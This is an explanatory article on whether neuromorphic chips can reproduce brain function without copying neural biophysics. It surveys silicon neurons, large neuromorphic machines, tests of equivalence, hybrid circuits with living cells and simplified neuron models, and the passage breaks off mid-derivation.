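# Can neuromorphic hardware reproduce brain-like function without copying the brain's physics and chemistry?

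## What is neuromorphic hardware, and what would count as reproducing brain function?

Neuromorphic hardware is computing hardware organised into artificial neurons and synapses, which are modelled on the brain's nerve cells and the junctions between them. Most of it is made of silicon. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) defines the wider field to include algorithms as well as chips. Some researchers build these machines to run artificial intelligence on very little energy, and others to simulate parts of a nervous system in order to understand it, as neuromorphic engineer Oliver Rhodes told Scallan (2026) in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*.

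A chip has to meet different requirements for the two purposes. If it recognises speech using very little power, an engineer has no reason to care whether its internal workings resemble an ear's. But a neurologist who wants to know what a drug will do to a patient's brain cares a great deal whether the chip works like the brain internally, because the drug acts on the brain's internal workings. Whether a chip can reproduce what the brain does therefore depends on what has to be the same.

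### How a neuron works

A neuron's thin, oily membrane separates the salty fluid inside the cell from the salty fluid outside. Pumps in the membrane push sodium ions (charged atoms) out and pull potassium ions in, and some of the potassium leaks back out. This leaves the inside of a resting neuron about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the outside, a difference called the membrane potential. It changes when ion channels, protein pores in the membrane, open or close and let particular ions through.

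Many channels respond to the membrane potential, and this feedback produces the neuron's signal. Once incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, near −50 millivolts in many cells, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in. The inflow raises the voltage, which opens more sodium channels and raises it further. Within about a millisecond, the inside of the cell is positive. Then the sodium channels shut, slower potassium channels open, and potassium flows out, bringing the voltage back down. The whole pulse is called a spike, or action potential. One cell's spikes all look much alike, so their effect on downstream cells depends mostly on when and how often they come.

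The spike runs along the axon, the cell's output branch, to its synapses. At a typical synapse, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and opens ion channels in the next cell. Excitatory synapses push that cell towards its threshold, and inhibitory ones hold it back. The cell receives these inputs on its dendrites, branches that often have voltage-sensitive channels of their own. Two inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a different effect from the same two inputs on separate branches. The effect of an input also fades as charge leaks out through the membrane, usually over tens of milliseconds, so if the next input comes too late, little of that charge is left for it to add to.

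Synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some of these changes fade in under a second, and some last for years. The lasting changes are popularly summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together", meaning that a neuron comes to respond more strongly to inputs that are active when it is. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once.

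### Where the chips came from

Carver Mead, a microelectronics researcher at the California Institute of Technology, named the field around 1990. He had noticed that the current through a transistor run at very low voltage grows exponentially with its control voltage, much as the number of open ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane grows over part of the membrane's voltage range. Silicon could therefore imitate some nerve-cell behaviour directly, without a program.

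An early demonstration was an artificial retina. Scientific American's *Neuromorphic Microchips*, a 2006 article by the engineer Kwabena Boahen, describes how Mead and Misha Mahowald reproduced the first three of the retina's five cell layers in electronics. Kareem Zaghloul, a student of Boahen's, reproduced all five in 2001. Zaghloul's chip made spikes through the same kind of feedback as a membrane. Transistors sent current back to the point in the circuit whose voltage controlled them, so a rise in voltage increased the current, which raised the voltage further until it shot to its maximum. No sodium moved, but the feedback was still a physical process in which a voltage drove its own increase.

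The brain's wiring could not be copied the same way, because metal wires on a finished chip cannot grow or move, and a chip has far too few pins to give each cell its own line. Engineers used address-event communication instead. Every time one of the retina chip's 3,600 output cells spiked, the chip sent out a 13-bit number that identified the cell, and a second chip looked the number up in a table and recreated the spike at the right place. Changing an entry in the table reroutes the "axon". Designers still use circuit physics to imitate the cell and digital bookkeeping to replace the wires. In *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* (Physics Today, 2023), Johannes Schemmel, who leads the BrainScaleS project at Heidelberg University, explains that analog circuits behave like the neurons and synapses, and digital messages run between them.

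### How much physics the machines borrow

The simplest way to sort today's machines is by how much of the neuron's behaviour they leave to the physics of the device.

In digital neuromorphic chips, nothing electrical rises and falls as a neuron's voltage does. SpiNNaker 2, which TU Dresden developed with the University of Manchester, and Intel's Loihi 2 store the membrane potential as a number in memory. In the most common scheme, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a core reduces that number slightly to represent leakage and adds a weight for each spike that has arrived. If the total passes a threshold, the core sends out a spike message and resets the number. This approach gives programmers more freedom to choose how the neurons behave. SpiNNaker 2 has 152 general-purpose processor cores, and on Loihi 2 the programmer writes the neuron's behaviour in microcode, as *Convolutional Sparse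 Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes. Either chip could in principle run far more elaborate neurons, but in practice speed and memory limits favour simpler ones. In one benchmark in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), the neurons lacked synaptic time constants, so the current from an incoming spike did not fade over time as it does in tissue.

Analog chips use the physics of their circuits to imitate neurons. On BrainScaleS-2, each neuron is a circuit in which the voltage on a small capacitor represents the membrane potential. Charge leaks off the capacitor roughly as it leaks through a membrane, so the voltage follows a similar equation without a processor computing it. The circuits also run about 1,000 times faster than living cells. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes the drawbacks of this design. A digital core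 can update hundreds of neurons in turn, but an analog circuit runs continuously and can represent only one, so a network larger than the 512 neurons on a chip needs more chips. A spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips, which at a thousandfold speed-up corresponds to about a millisecond in the brain, or roughly a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. Many networks can tolerate this delay, and operators can slow the circuits down for those that cannot.

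A third group of devices borrows physics in the material itself. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, so it can store and apply a synapse's strength in the same place. Some memristors shift ions inside a solid film, and some experimental transistors draw ions in from a fluid or gel. These come closer to a membrane than ordinary silicon does, though the ions and their surroundings are usually different. They are also still small. The timeline in Kudithipudi and colleagues' review lists NeuRRAM, a chip built on resistive memory, at 12,300 neurons. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) describes a rack in Singapore that uses living neurons as its components, in 20 units that each draw about 25 watts according to the company behind them. Because the rack uses living tissue, it doesn't address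 whether hardware can reproduce brain-like function without it.

Hardware that shares more of the brain's physics does not necessarily imitate the brain more accurately. A digital core running detailed equations for every ion channel may match a real neuron's behavior more closely than an analog circuit based on a simple equation.

### How large the machines are

The largest machine by neuron count is probably the SpiNNaker 2 system in Dresden. *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (TU Dresden, 2025) reports that it has 35,000 chips and over five million cores, and *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025) states that it will simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. Smaller machines of the same kind are being installed elsewhere. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, November 2026) reports one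 at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre with 656,640 cores, equivalent to one of the Dresden machine's eight racks.

Darwin Monkey, at Zhejiang University, has 960 chips with more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025). Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel compares the machine's 1.15 billion neurons to an owl's brain, and says it is "not intended for neuroscience modeling". The analog systems are far smaller. A single older-generation BrainScaleS wafer has nearly 200,000 neurons, according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026), and a full 24-chip BrainScaleS-2 unit has about 12,000.

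The fly's figures in the table below come from its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) gives them for the version that researchers have run on Loihi 2. The human figures are those used in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Nobody has counted all its synapses, and the range in the table is a rough estimate.

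| Brain or machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | about 360 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 100 billion to 1 trillion | thousands |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 trillion | about 1,200 |
| BrainScaleS-2, 24 chips | 12,000 | 3 million | about 256 |
| BrainScaleS wafer | 200,000 | 44 million | about 220 |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 |
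| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |
| SpiNNaker 2, Dresden | up to 5 billion | depends on the network | depends on the network |

The last column matters most. Comparisons with owls and monkeys are based on neuron counts. Hala Point could hold as many neurons as sixteen mouse brains, but only as many synapses as one at most. Designers can trade one quantity for the other. On the BrainScaleS wafer, for example, several neuron circuits can combine into one larger neuron with more than 10,000 synapses, which leaves fewer neurons.

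The neuron counts are upper limits. The Dresden figure comes from multiplying five million cores by 1,000 neurons per core, as eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* shows. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) gives a range of 250 to 1,000 neurons per core, depending on how densely they connect, and at 250 the machine would hold about 1.3 billion. In *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026), a densely connected network fitted at most 32 neurons on a core, and 16 when the researchers also wanted to record a 2,000-neuron version in which each cell had about 1,000 inputs. They stored the connections in their own format, so 32 is not a general limit, but 1,000 inputs is roughly what a human neuron gets in the table above. Similarly, one Loihi 2 chip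 has room for about a million neurons and 120 million synapses, enough in principle for the whole fly connectome, but the researchers who put the connectome on Loihi 2 used twelve chips.

Ordinary computers have meanwhile run larger simulations. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, matching the numbers in a human brain, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Size alone is therefore no longer the obstacle to reproducing a brain, but the simulation leaves out important biological detail. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units. The program uses brain scans to set how strongly each small region connects to each other region, then draws the individual synapses at random within those limits. The synapses never change because, according to the team, biologists do not yet know enough about plasticity to set its parameters across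 a whole brain.

### Four tests

Whether such a simulation has reproduced a brain depends on the test. There are at least four distinct tests, ordered from weak to strong, and each stronger test rules out systems that would wrongly pass the one before it.

1. Same task performance. Given the same inputs, the machine does the job as well as the nervous system does: it recognises the face or keeps the body upright. Nothing inside it has to match.
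2. Same activity statistics. The machine's spikes resemble recorded ones in whatever measures the experimenter picks, for instance firing rates, the spread of intervals between spikes, how far cells fire together, or the speed of a rhythm.
3. Same response to interventions. If someone damages a part, applies a drug or stimulates a cell, the machine's activity changes in the way the tissue's does.
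4. Same causal process. The machine's activity comes about through the same steps as in the tissue, with a counterpart for each part that matters and for what that part does to the others.

Before running the intervention test, researchers have to decide which change to the chip corresponds to which change in the tissue. This is easy for a lesion, since deleting a neuron or a connection means much the same thing in both. It is harder for a drug that blocks one type of potassium channel, because if the chip's neurons have no potassium channels, there is nothing to block. The chip's makers can guess at an equivalent, such as a slightly lower threshold, but the result then depends on that guess as well as on the chip.

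The causal test also depends on the level of detail. Two machines can share the same steps at the level of cells but differ at the level of ion channels, so anyone who says that a chip works the way the brain does needs to specify the level. Whether the materials count as part of the process is a separate dispute.

### A rhythm that passes one test and fails the next

A small invented example shows the tests coming apart. Take two neurons that inhibit each other, so that while one fires the other stays silent, and then they swap. Pairs like this help to pace the heartbeat of a leech. Suppose the swap comes about as follows. Inhibition holds the silent cell at −70 millivolts. The low voltage slowly opens a set of channels whose current pulls the cell back up towards −40 millivolts, with a time constant of half a second. When the cell reaches −50 it starts to fire and silences its partner.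 The silence lasts

T = 0.5 s × ln[(−40 + 70) / (−40 + 50)] = 0.5 s × ln 3 ≈ 0.55 s,

and a full cycle takes about 1.1 seconds.

A timer that switches between two output wires every 0.55 seconds would drive a pump just as well as the pair, so it passes the task test, but it fails the activity test because it produces no spikes.

If the timer instead plays back an hour of spikes recorded from the living pair, every statistic of the activity will match. But if the connections between the two cells are cut, both cells in the animal fire continuously because they no longer inhibit each other. The recording keeps alternating, so it fails the intervention test.

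A chip with two leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that inhibit each other does better. Its designer gives each neuron a fatigue term that builds up as it fires, tuned so that after 0.55 seconds the active neuron weakens enough for the other to start firing. This gives the right rhythm, and cutting the connections stops the alternation, as it does in the animal. Suppose a drug blocks some of the slow channels in the living pair, so that their current pulls the silent cell's voltage only towards −48 millivolts. The silence then lengthens to 0.5 × ln(22/2), or about 1.2 seconds. With a little more of the drug, the current can no longer pull the voltage as far as −50 millivolts, so the silent cell never starts firing again and the rhythm stops. The chip has no such channels and keeps alternating every 0.55 seconds, so it fails the intervention test for the drug, although it passes for the lesion.

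The designer could fix this by adding a table that lengthens the fatigue time for each dose. The chip would then match every recorded drug trial but still fail the causal test, because its neurons switch when the active one fatigues, whereas the animal's switch when the silent one escapes inhibition. A new experiment would probably reveal the difference eventually. For example, a small steady current into the silent cell should shorten its silence more in the animal than on the chip.

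The essential dynamics of a neural system can then be defined as whatever a substitute must keep to pass the chosen test. For the leech-like pair, the task test requires only one number, 0.55 seconds. The activity test also requires the pattern of spikes within each burst. The lesion test adds the mutual inhibition, and the drug test adds the slow current and its voltage dependence.

The human-scale simulation on LineShine can represent some changes to the brain but not others. It can represent a surgeon's cut through the fibres between two brain regions, because scans determine how strongly those regions connect in the model. But the program generated individual synapses at random, so the model cannot represent a change at a specific synapse in a specific patient. Its synapses also never change, so it cannot show how the brain would rewire itself in the months after the operation.

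## How closely can an electronic circuit match a single nerve cell?

Most attempts to copy a particular neuron in silicon begin with an equation from 1952. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked it out from recordings of the squid's giant axon, and it describes how currents through ion channels produce a spike:

C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

V is the membrane potential. C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, so the left-hand side is the current charging the membrane. I is the current from synapses or an experimenter's electrode. The remaining terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and always-open "leak" channels.

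Each of these three currents follows Ohm's law, so it equals a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage. The driving voltage is the difference between V and the reversal potential E, the voltage at which the ion carrying the current stops flowing because the electrical force on it balances the difference in concentration. E is about +45 millivolts for sodium and −90 millivolts for potassium, so open sodium channels pull V up and open potassium channels pull it down.

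The factors m³h and n⁴ are the fractions of channels that are open. A sodium channel behaves roughly as if it had three gates that must all open, each with probability m, and one more that must not have closed yet, with probability h. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, then 10% of the sodium channels conduct. Every gate obeys the same kind of rule,

dm/dt = α(V) (1 − m) − β(V) m,

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open ones close. Both depend on V. The m gates respond quickly and the h and n gates slowly, which gives the spike its rise and fall. Neuroscientists call models with explicit ion channels conductance-based models.

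### Building the equation out of transistors

NeuroDyn, a four-neuron chip from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), has a circuit for each term. *Silicon Integrated Neuromorphic Neural Interfaces* (Wang, 2019) describes how the circuits correspond to the terms.

| Term | In the cell | On NeuroDyn |
|---|---|---|
| C | membrane storing charge | capacitor storing charge |
| V − E | electrical and concentration forces on an ion | difference between the capacitor's voltage and a fixed reference, at an amplifier's input |
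| g | how many channels there are | size of a current that a 10-bit number sets |
| m, h, n | share of gates open | three currents, which other circuits multiply together |
| α, β | how fast gates open and close | sums of seven currents, each switching on at a different voltage |

The capacitor does just what the membrane does. Multiplying the gates together is harder. NeuroDyn does it with transistors run at very low current, where the control voltage is proportional to the logarithm of the current, so adding voltages around a loop of transistors multiplies their currents. The circuit reproduces the driving voltage less exactly, because the amplifier's output is proportional to V − E only while the difference is small, and then levels off. With the gain in Wang's model, a difference of 100 millivolts on the chip produces about two-thirds of the current that Ohm's law would give.

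Each neuron on the chip has 48 digital settings, 42 of which shape α and β, so one circuit can imitate many cell types. The synapses are adjustable too, and Wang used them to reproduce the responses of five kinds of receptor, the proteins that detect neurotransmitters.

### Why transistors resemble ion channels

The resemblance Carver Mead noticed between transistors and ion channels comes from the physics of heat. At low voltage, an electron gets through a transistor only if it has enough thermal energy to cross an energy barrier. The share of electrons with enough energy falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The control voltage lowers the barrier in proportion to its size, so the current rises exponentially with the voltage. In an ion channel, thermal motion flips a protein between closed and open shapes, and the membrane potential changes the energy difference between them. While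 most channels are still closed, the number of open ones also rises exponentially with the voltage.

Ion channels are far more sensitive to voltage than transistors. In the squid axon, according to Wang, the sodium conductance grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 3.9 millivolts, and the potassium conductance does so for every 4.8. A transistor needs about 40 millivolts for the same growth in current. A rise of 10 millivolts therefore multiplies the conductances by 8 to 13 but increases the transistor's current by only 28%. The channel's response is steeper because several charged parts of the protein move together, with the effect of about six electron charges, whereas electrons cross the transistor's barrier one at a time.

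Designers can compensate by stretching the voltage scale. They also have to add capacitors to slow the circuit's "gates", because a transistor responds to its control voltage almost at once, while a potassium channel takes milliseconds. The reference voltages that stand in for the reversal potentials come from a power supply, whereas a cell's reversal potentials come from ion concentrations, which heavy firing can change.

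### Fitting a circuit to a real cell

Misha Mahowald, who had worked with Mead on the silicon retina, and Rodney Douglas built an early silicon neuron in 1991. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, it responded to an input current by firing in the same pattern as a neuron from the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The voltage scale was ten times larger, with 1 volt on the chip for every 100 millivolts in the cell, roughly as expected from the transistor's shallower slope. But similar responses to one input don't show whether the chip would match the cell on inputs it wasn't tuned for.

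Later groups tested this by fitting a circuit to one part of a recording and predicting the rest. Wang's team used recordings from interneurons (cells with local connections) in a song-control area of the zebra finch brain. Experimenters had injected a complicated, varying current into the cells and recorded the voltage. A computer adjusted the settings of NeuroDyn's equations until they followed the first third of a second of the recording, and the team used the fitted equations to predict what came next. The team then loaded the settings onto the chip without retuning them.

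Wang concluded that the chip reproduced the cells' behaviour on new input "at least qualitatively". It captured some of the spiking, but the equations represented the smaller voltage changes between spikes less well. The model had only sodium, potassium and leak currents, while these cells are known to have at least two kinds of calcium current and probably other currents too. An earlier trial also showed that a fit can predict voltage closely and still get a conductance wrong. The team fitted the equations to NeuroDyn's own output, and the fit put the sodium conductance at 295 when the chip's actual setting was 600.

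*Optimal solid state neurons* (Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) describes a circuit that lets the designer set the voltage range over which each channel goes from closed to open. In ordinary silicon designs, temperature fixes this range, although in real neurons it varies from one channel type to another. The circuit also subtracts an "inactivation" current from an "activation" current instead of multiplying m³ by h, and no current flows if the result would be negative.

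They first tested whether the circuit's equations could imitate a standard Hodgkin–Huxley model with the same three currents. On new inputs, the agreement in spike times scored 97% and 91%, where 100% means that every spike matches and 0% is the level expected by chance. Subtracting the gates therefore worked nearly as well as multiplying them.

Matching a real cell was much harder. The team took a pyramidal neuron, an excitatory cell type, from a rat's hippocampus and fitted a six-current version of the equations to 940 milliseconds of its voltage. The injected current mixed chaotic fluctuations with sudden steps to activate all the channels. Over the next two seconds, the predicted and recorded voltages agreed by 94%, but the spike times agreed by only 29%. On another input, the figures were 95.5% and 43%. The team made these predictions by running the circuit's equations on a computer,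 having checked that a three-current chip behaved almost exactly as its equations predicted.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues describe the circuit's responses as nearly identical to the cell's, and voltage agreement was 94–97% across 60 test inputs. But voltage agreement is a lenient measure for a cell that is quiet most of the time.

If a hypothetical cell fires five one-millisecond spikes a second and otherwise rests, a model that never fires is wrong only 0.5% of the time. The model's root-mean-square error, the usual measure of average error, is √0.005, or about 7% of the spike's height, so it scores 93%. The spike-time score matters more because downstream cells respond to the spikes. A living cell doesn't repeat its own spike times perfectly, so a fair target is somewhat below 100%, but scores of 29% and 43% still leave much of the spike timing unexplained.

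Most of that loss probably arises because the equations don't fully describe the cell, since they did well when the target was a model with known channels. The team left out some of the rat cell's channels that sit far out on its dendrites, because it injected current into the cell body. The equations might be less accurate for an input arriving on a dendrite.

### Putting an electronic neuron into a living circuit

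A more direct test is to wire the circuit to living cells. An electrode reads a cell's voltage, the electronics calculate the current a synapse would pass, and the electrode injects that current into the cell. Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, did this with neurons simulated on a signal-processing board, but analog neurons can do it without a program.

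The best-known case uses the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. Its pyloric rhythm depends on three pacemaker cells, one anterior burster and two pyloric dilators, that fire in bursts together. In Wang's account of *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000), killing the anterior burster destroyed the rhythm and left the dilator firing continuously. Electrically coupling the dilator to an electronic neuron restored the bursting. The physicist Henry Abarbanel described this to UCSD (1999) as creating and then curing lobster "epilepsy."

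The electronic neuron ran a simplified set of equations that produces bursts, with no counterpart to individual ion channels. In a further experiment, the team set it to fire chaotically, and the dilator was also firing irregularly on its own. Once coupled, the two settled into synchronised bursts. The rhythm therefore came partly from the coupling, and a replacement could restore it without being much like the lost cell.

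An experiment on another lobster species supports the same conclusion. Researchers connected a silicon dilator neuron to a living bursting neuron so that each inhibited the other, then varied the silicon neuron's calcium conductance. With no calcium conductance, the silicon neuron fired steadily between the living neuron's bursts, and with a lot it fired three bursts in each gap. The two neurons alternated throughout, so alternation alone is weak evidence that an electronic neuron matches the original.

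The spiny lobster experiment restored one rhythm after the loss of one cell. UCSD described replacing the other neurons, one at a time, as the next step. The electrical coupling also left out the transmitter that a real anterior burster releases onto other cells. Researchers must also search for a coupling strength and model settings that work, a process that Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023) have since automated in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*. Restoring a rhythm after such a search is weaker evidence that the circuit matches the cell than restoring it with settings chosen in advance.

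An experiment with leech neurons provides better evidence. Wang describes a hybrid version of the leech's pair of heartbeat neurons, with one living cell and one silicon cell based on the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The experimenters varied a current that helps a silent cell recover, like the slow current in the earlier example. Increasing it in either cell shortened that cell's silent periods without changing the length of its bursts. The silicon neuron therefore passed the intervention test, at least for this current.

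In a third preparation, a silicon neuron replaced a connection that dissection had cut. Slicing a guinea pig's thalamus, a relay station for the senses, separates its relay cells from the inhibitory cells they normally form a loop with. With a silicon inhibitory cell in place, the loop again produced spindle waves, a rhythm of sleep, and behaved like the intact loop in ferret slices. The researchers then applied noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in waking, and the relay cell passed on signals from a simulated retina more faithfully. The drug acted only on the living cell because the silicon cell has no receptors, so an experimenter had to adjust the silicon cell's inhibition of the relay cell by hand.

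### Neurons and synapses that move ions

Some newer devices generate spikes in the material itself. In one common type of memristor, voltage drives silver ions through an insulator until they form a thin conducting thread, which makes the resistance drop suddenly and lets a pulse of current through. A device whose thread then dissolves can fire again and serve as a neuron, while one whose thread lasts can serve as a synapse. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) presents devices of the first kind as replicating the electrochemical behaviour of brain cells. Ions do move in them, but silver ions moving through a solid are very different from sodium and potassium ions crossing a membrane through separate channels.

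Matching a nerve cell's firing speed is difficult. Artificial neurons made from soft organic materials tend to fire too slowly and those made from metal oxides too fast, Mark Hersam of Northwestern University told Live Science (*Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*). In April 2026 his group reported artificial neurons printed from flakes of molybdenum disulfide and graphene. Partly breaking down the polymer in the ink confines the current to narrow paths, and past a certain point the device switches abruptly, producing a spike. By tuning the device, the group produced single spikes, trains of spikes and bursts at speeds normal for biological neurons.

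When the group placed these devices beside slices of mouse brain, the mouse neurons fired at the same pace as the devices. This shows that the signals can drive living cells, but not that the devices could replace neurons, since a plain pulse generator can also pace them. Timothée Levi, a bioelectronics researcher outside the project, said that such control works "for a short time but not yet for a long time".

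Other devices are built for speed. *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins* (Uko, 2026) reports a printed, flexible array of 100 artificial synapses that switch in nanoseconds, around a million times faster than events at a living synapse. This speed is useful for computing but doesn't help a circuit match a cell in real time.

The device closest to a synapse's chemistry is probably the one that Scott Keene and colleagues built in 2020. They grew dopamine-releasing cells on a transistor made of a conducting polymer. Dopamine from the cells gave up electrons at an electrode, which moved ions into the polymer and changed the conductance of this artificial connection. The change lasted after the dopamine had gone. But the electrode responds to dopamine because the molecule oxidises easily, whereas a neuron detects it with receptors. Different receptor types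 can make the same dopamine excite one cell and quieten another.

### A silicon neuron with adjustable firing

*A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (Mendolia, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a silicon neuron that changes its firing pattern as a living neuron does under neuromodulators. Changing one control current moves the circuit smoothly between steady spiking and bursting, and the circuit does this with very little power. Silicon neurons with several firing modes already existed. Kohno, Sekikawa and Aihara (2017), for example, described one that can be set to five. Antipov reported on the new circuit in November 2026 in *Ещё одна привилегия живого мозга досталась машинам. Кремниевый нейрон научился менять поведение*.

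Mendolia and colleagues reproduced the feedback loops that ion channels create, rather than each channel itself. A fast positive loop acts like sodium channels and starts the spike. A slow positive loop acts like a type of calcium channel and makes bursts possible. A slow negative loop and an even slower one act like potassium channels and end the spike and the burst, respectively. Strengthening the slow positive loop turns single spikes into bursts, and strengthening it further adds more spikes to each burst. Relay cells in the thalamus switch between similar patterns, but in those cells a drop in membrane potential causes the change.

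Turning down the slow positive loop on this chip corresponds to applying a drug that blocks the calcium channel, but no adjustment corresponds to a drug that acts on only one of several potassium channels sharing a loop.

The circuit's response to temperature also resembles a neuron's. Between 5 and 45 °C, the measured firing rate rose from about 0.5 to 25 spikes or bursts a second, while the type of firing stayed the same. The rate grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten degrees, and the gates of many ion channels speed up by a similar amount. On the chip, however, the increase comes from transistor currents, which grow with temperature.

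### When identical circuits differ

Mendolia and colleagues' test chip had 16 copies of the neuron. All could spike and burst, but each needed its own control settings because of mismatch, the slight manufacturing differences between transistors of the same design. The exponential law magnifies these differences, so a transistor whose threshold is 10 millivolts lower than its neighbour's passes about 28% more current at the same control voltage.

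The team simulated 200 copies of an improved layout, each with random manufacturing errors. At the lowest currents, 20–25% of the copies did not fire regularly. Among spiking neurons, the firing rates had a standard deviation of 36% of the mean, and only about half of the neurons meant to burst did so. With currents 1,000 times larger, every copy fired and the standard deviation fell to 11%, but 23% of the bursting neurons still slipped into slow spiking. Greater accuracy therefore requires more power. The energy figure of 40 to 200 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike also comes from simulation.

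One remedy is to measure the errors and correct them. Wang's team did this on NeuroDyn by estimating a correction factor for each current, a calibration that each chip needs once. Another remedy is to average over many neurons. If the errors are independent, the error in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, so 100 neurons whose firing rates have a spread of 36% give an average rate accurate to about 3.6%.

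However, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the neurons share, such as one caused by a change in temperature. If a quarter of the neurons are silent, the average is a quarter too low regardless of how many there are, unless the designer rescales it. Averaging neurons that burst with neurons that don't gives a result that describes neither group. Mendolia and Franci (2026) explain that mismatched neurons under a constant input run at different rates and drift out of step, so their average may have no rhythm. Some circuits also have no population to average over. The lobster, for example, has only one anterior burster neuron.

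Living neurons also differ widely in their numbers of ion channels, and researchers at the University of Liège have studied how they still work reliably. They do so partly because they monitor their own activity and make more or fewer channels in response. Filée tried a similar approach on ultra-low-power silicon neurons, using a controller that tracks and adjusts a neuron's excitability. After calibration, the controller could regulate the neurons' firing despite their mismatch.

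## What do simplified neuron models lose?

NeuroDyn uses so much circuitry to model ion channels that the whole chip holds only four neurons. Machines with millions of neurons use far simpler equations. Some of what these equations leave out is easy to add back, but it is harder to restore the way an input's effect depends on where it reaches the cell.

### From ion channels to a threshold

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations track four changing quantities: the membrane potential and three kinds of gate. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician working on the brain, published a model with only two:

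dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30, v returns to c and u increases by d.

Here v is the membrane potential in millivolts, time is in milliseconds, I is the input, and u is a "recovery" variable that pulls the voltage down. The squared term makes a rising voltage rise faster, which stands in for the positive feedback of the sodium channels. A separate rule, not the equations, ends the spike by resetting the voltage. The rule also adds d to u, which makes the next spike a little harder to produce.

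With a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8, the model fires quickly when a steady input begins and then slows down (adaptation), as many excitatory cells in the cortex do. With c = −50 and d = 2, it fires in bursts, because the voltage restarts close to the threshold and it spikes several times before u grows enough to stop it.

The model reproduces adaptation and bursting but has no ion channels. Modellers choose its four constants to produce a particular firing pattern, so it again has no direct way to represent a drug that blocks one type of channel.

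The leaky integrate-and-fire model also drops u and the squared term:

τ dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + RI

The time constant τ sets how fast charge leaks away, and R is the membrane's resistance. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and v resets to a fixed value. This reset erases all trace of earlier firing, so the model can't reproduce adaptation or bursting. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, v resets to rest, and a steady input pushes v towards 10 millivolts above rest. The neuron then fires every 20 × ln(10/3) ≈ 24 milliseconds, about 40 times a second, for as long as the input lasts.

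| Feature | Conductance-based | Izhikevich | Leaky integrate-and-fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ion channels and their speeds | yes | no | no |
| Adaptation | with the right channels | yes | no |
| Bursting | with the right channels | yes | no |
| Position of inputs on dendrites | if the model has branches | no | no |
| Graded signals to other cells | possible | not normally | not normally |

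The last row matters for cells that hardly spike. The retina's light receptors, for example, release more or less transmitter as their membrane potential changes smoothly. In a standard integrate-and-fire network, a cell's voltage has no effect on its neighbours until it crosses the threshold.

Simplified neuron models need far less computation than detailed ones. Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that simulating one millisecond takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, 13 with his own model and 5 with the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron. Restoring adaptation also takes little computation. "Generalized" integrate-and-fire models do it by adding currents that follow each spike, or a threshold that moves. *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* describes many such models, which the Allen Institute in Seattle built to reproduce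 recordings from mouse neurons. These models still treat the neuron as a single point, though, with no branches to receive inputs.

### How many inputs it takes to fire

An integrate-and-fire neuron often has a second equation for its synaptic input, g. The values below come from a model of the fruit fly's brain, with voltages counted from rest:

dv/dt = (g − v)/20 ms

dg/dt = −g/5 ms

Every synaptic contact that receives a spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g, and the cell fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. If a volley of spikes raises g to g₀ while the cell is at rest, the solution is

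v(t) = (g₀/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)).

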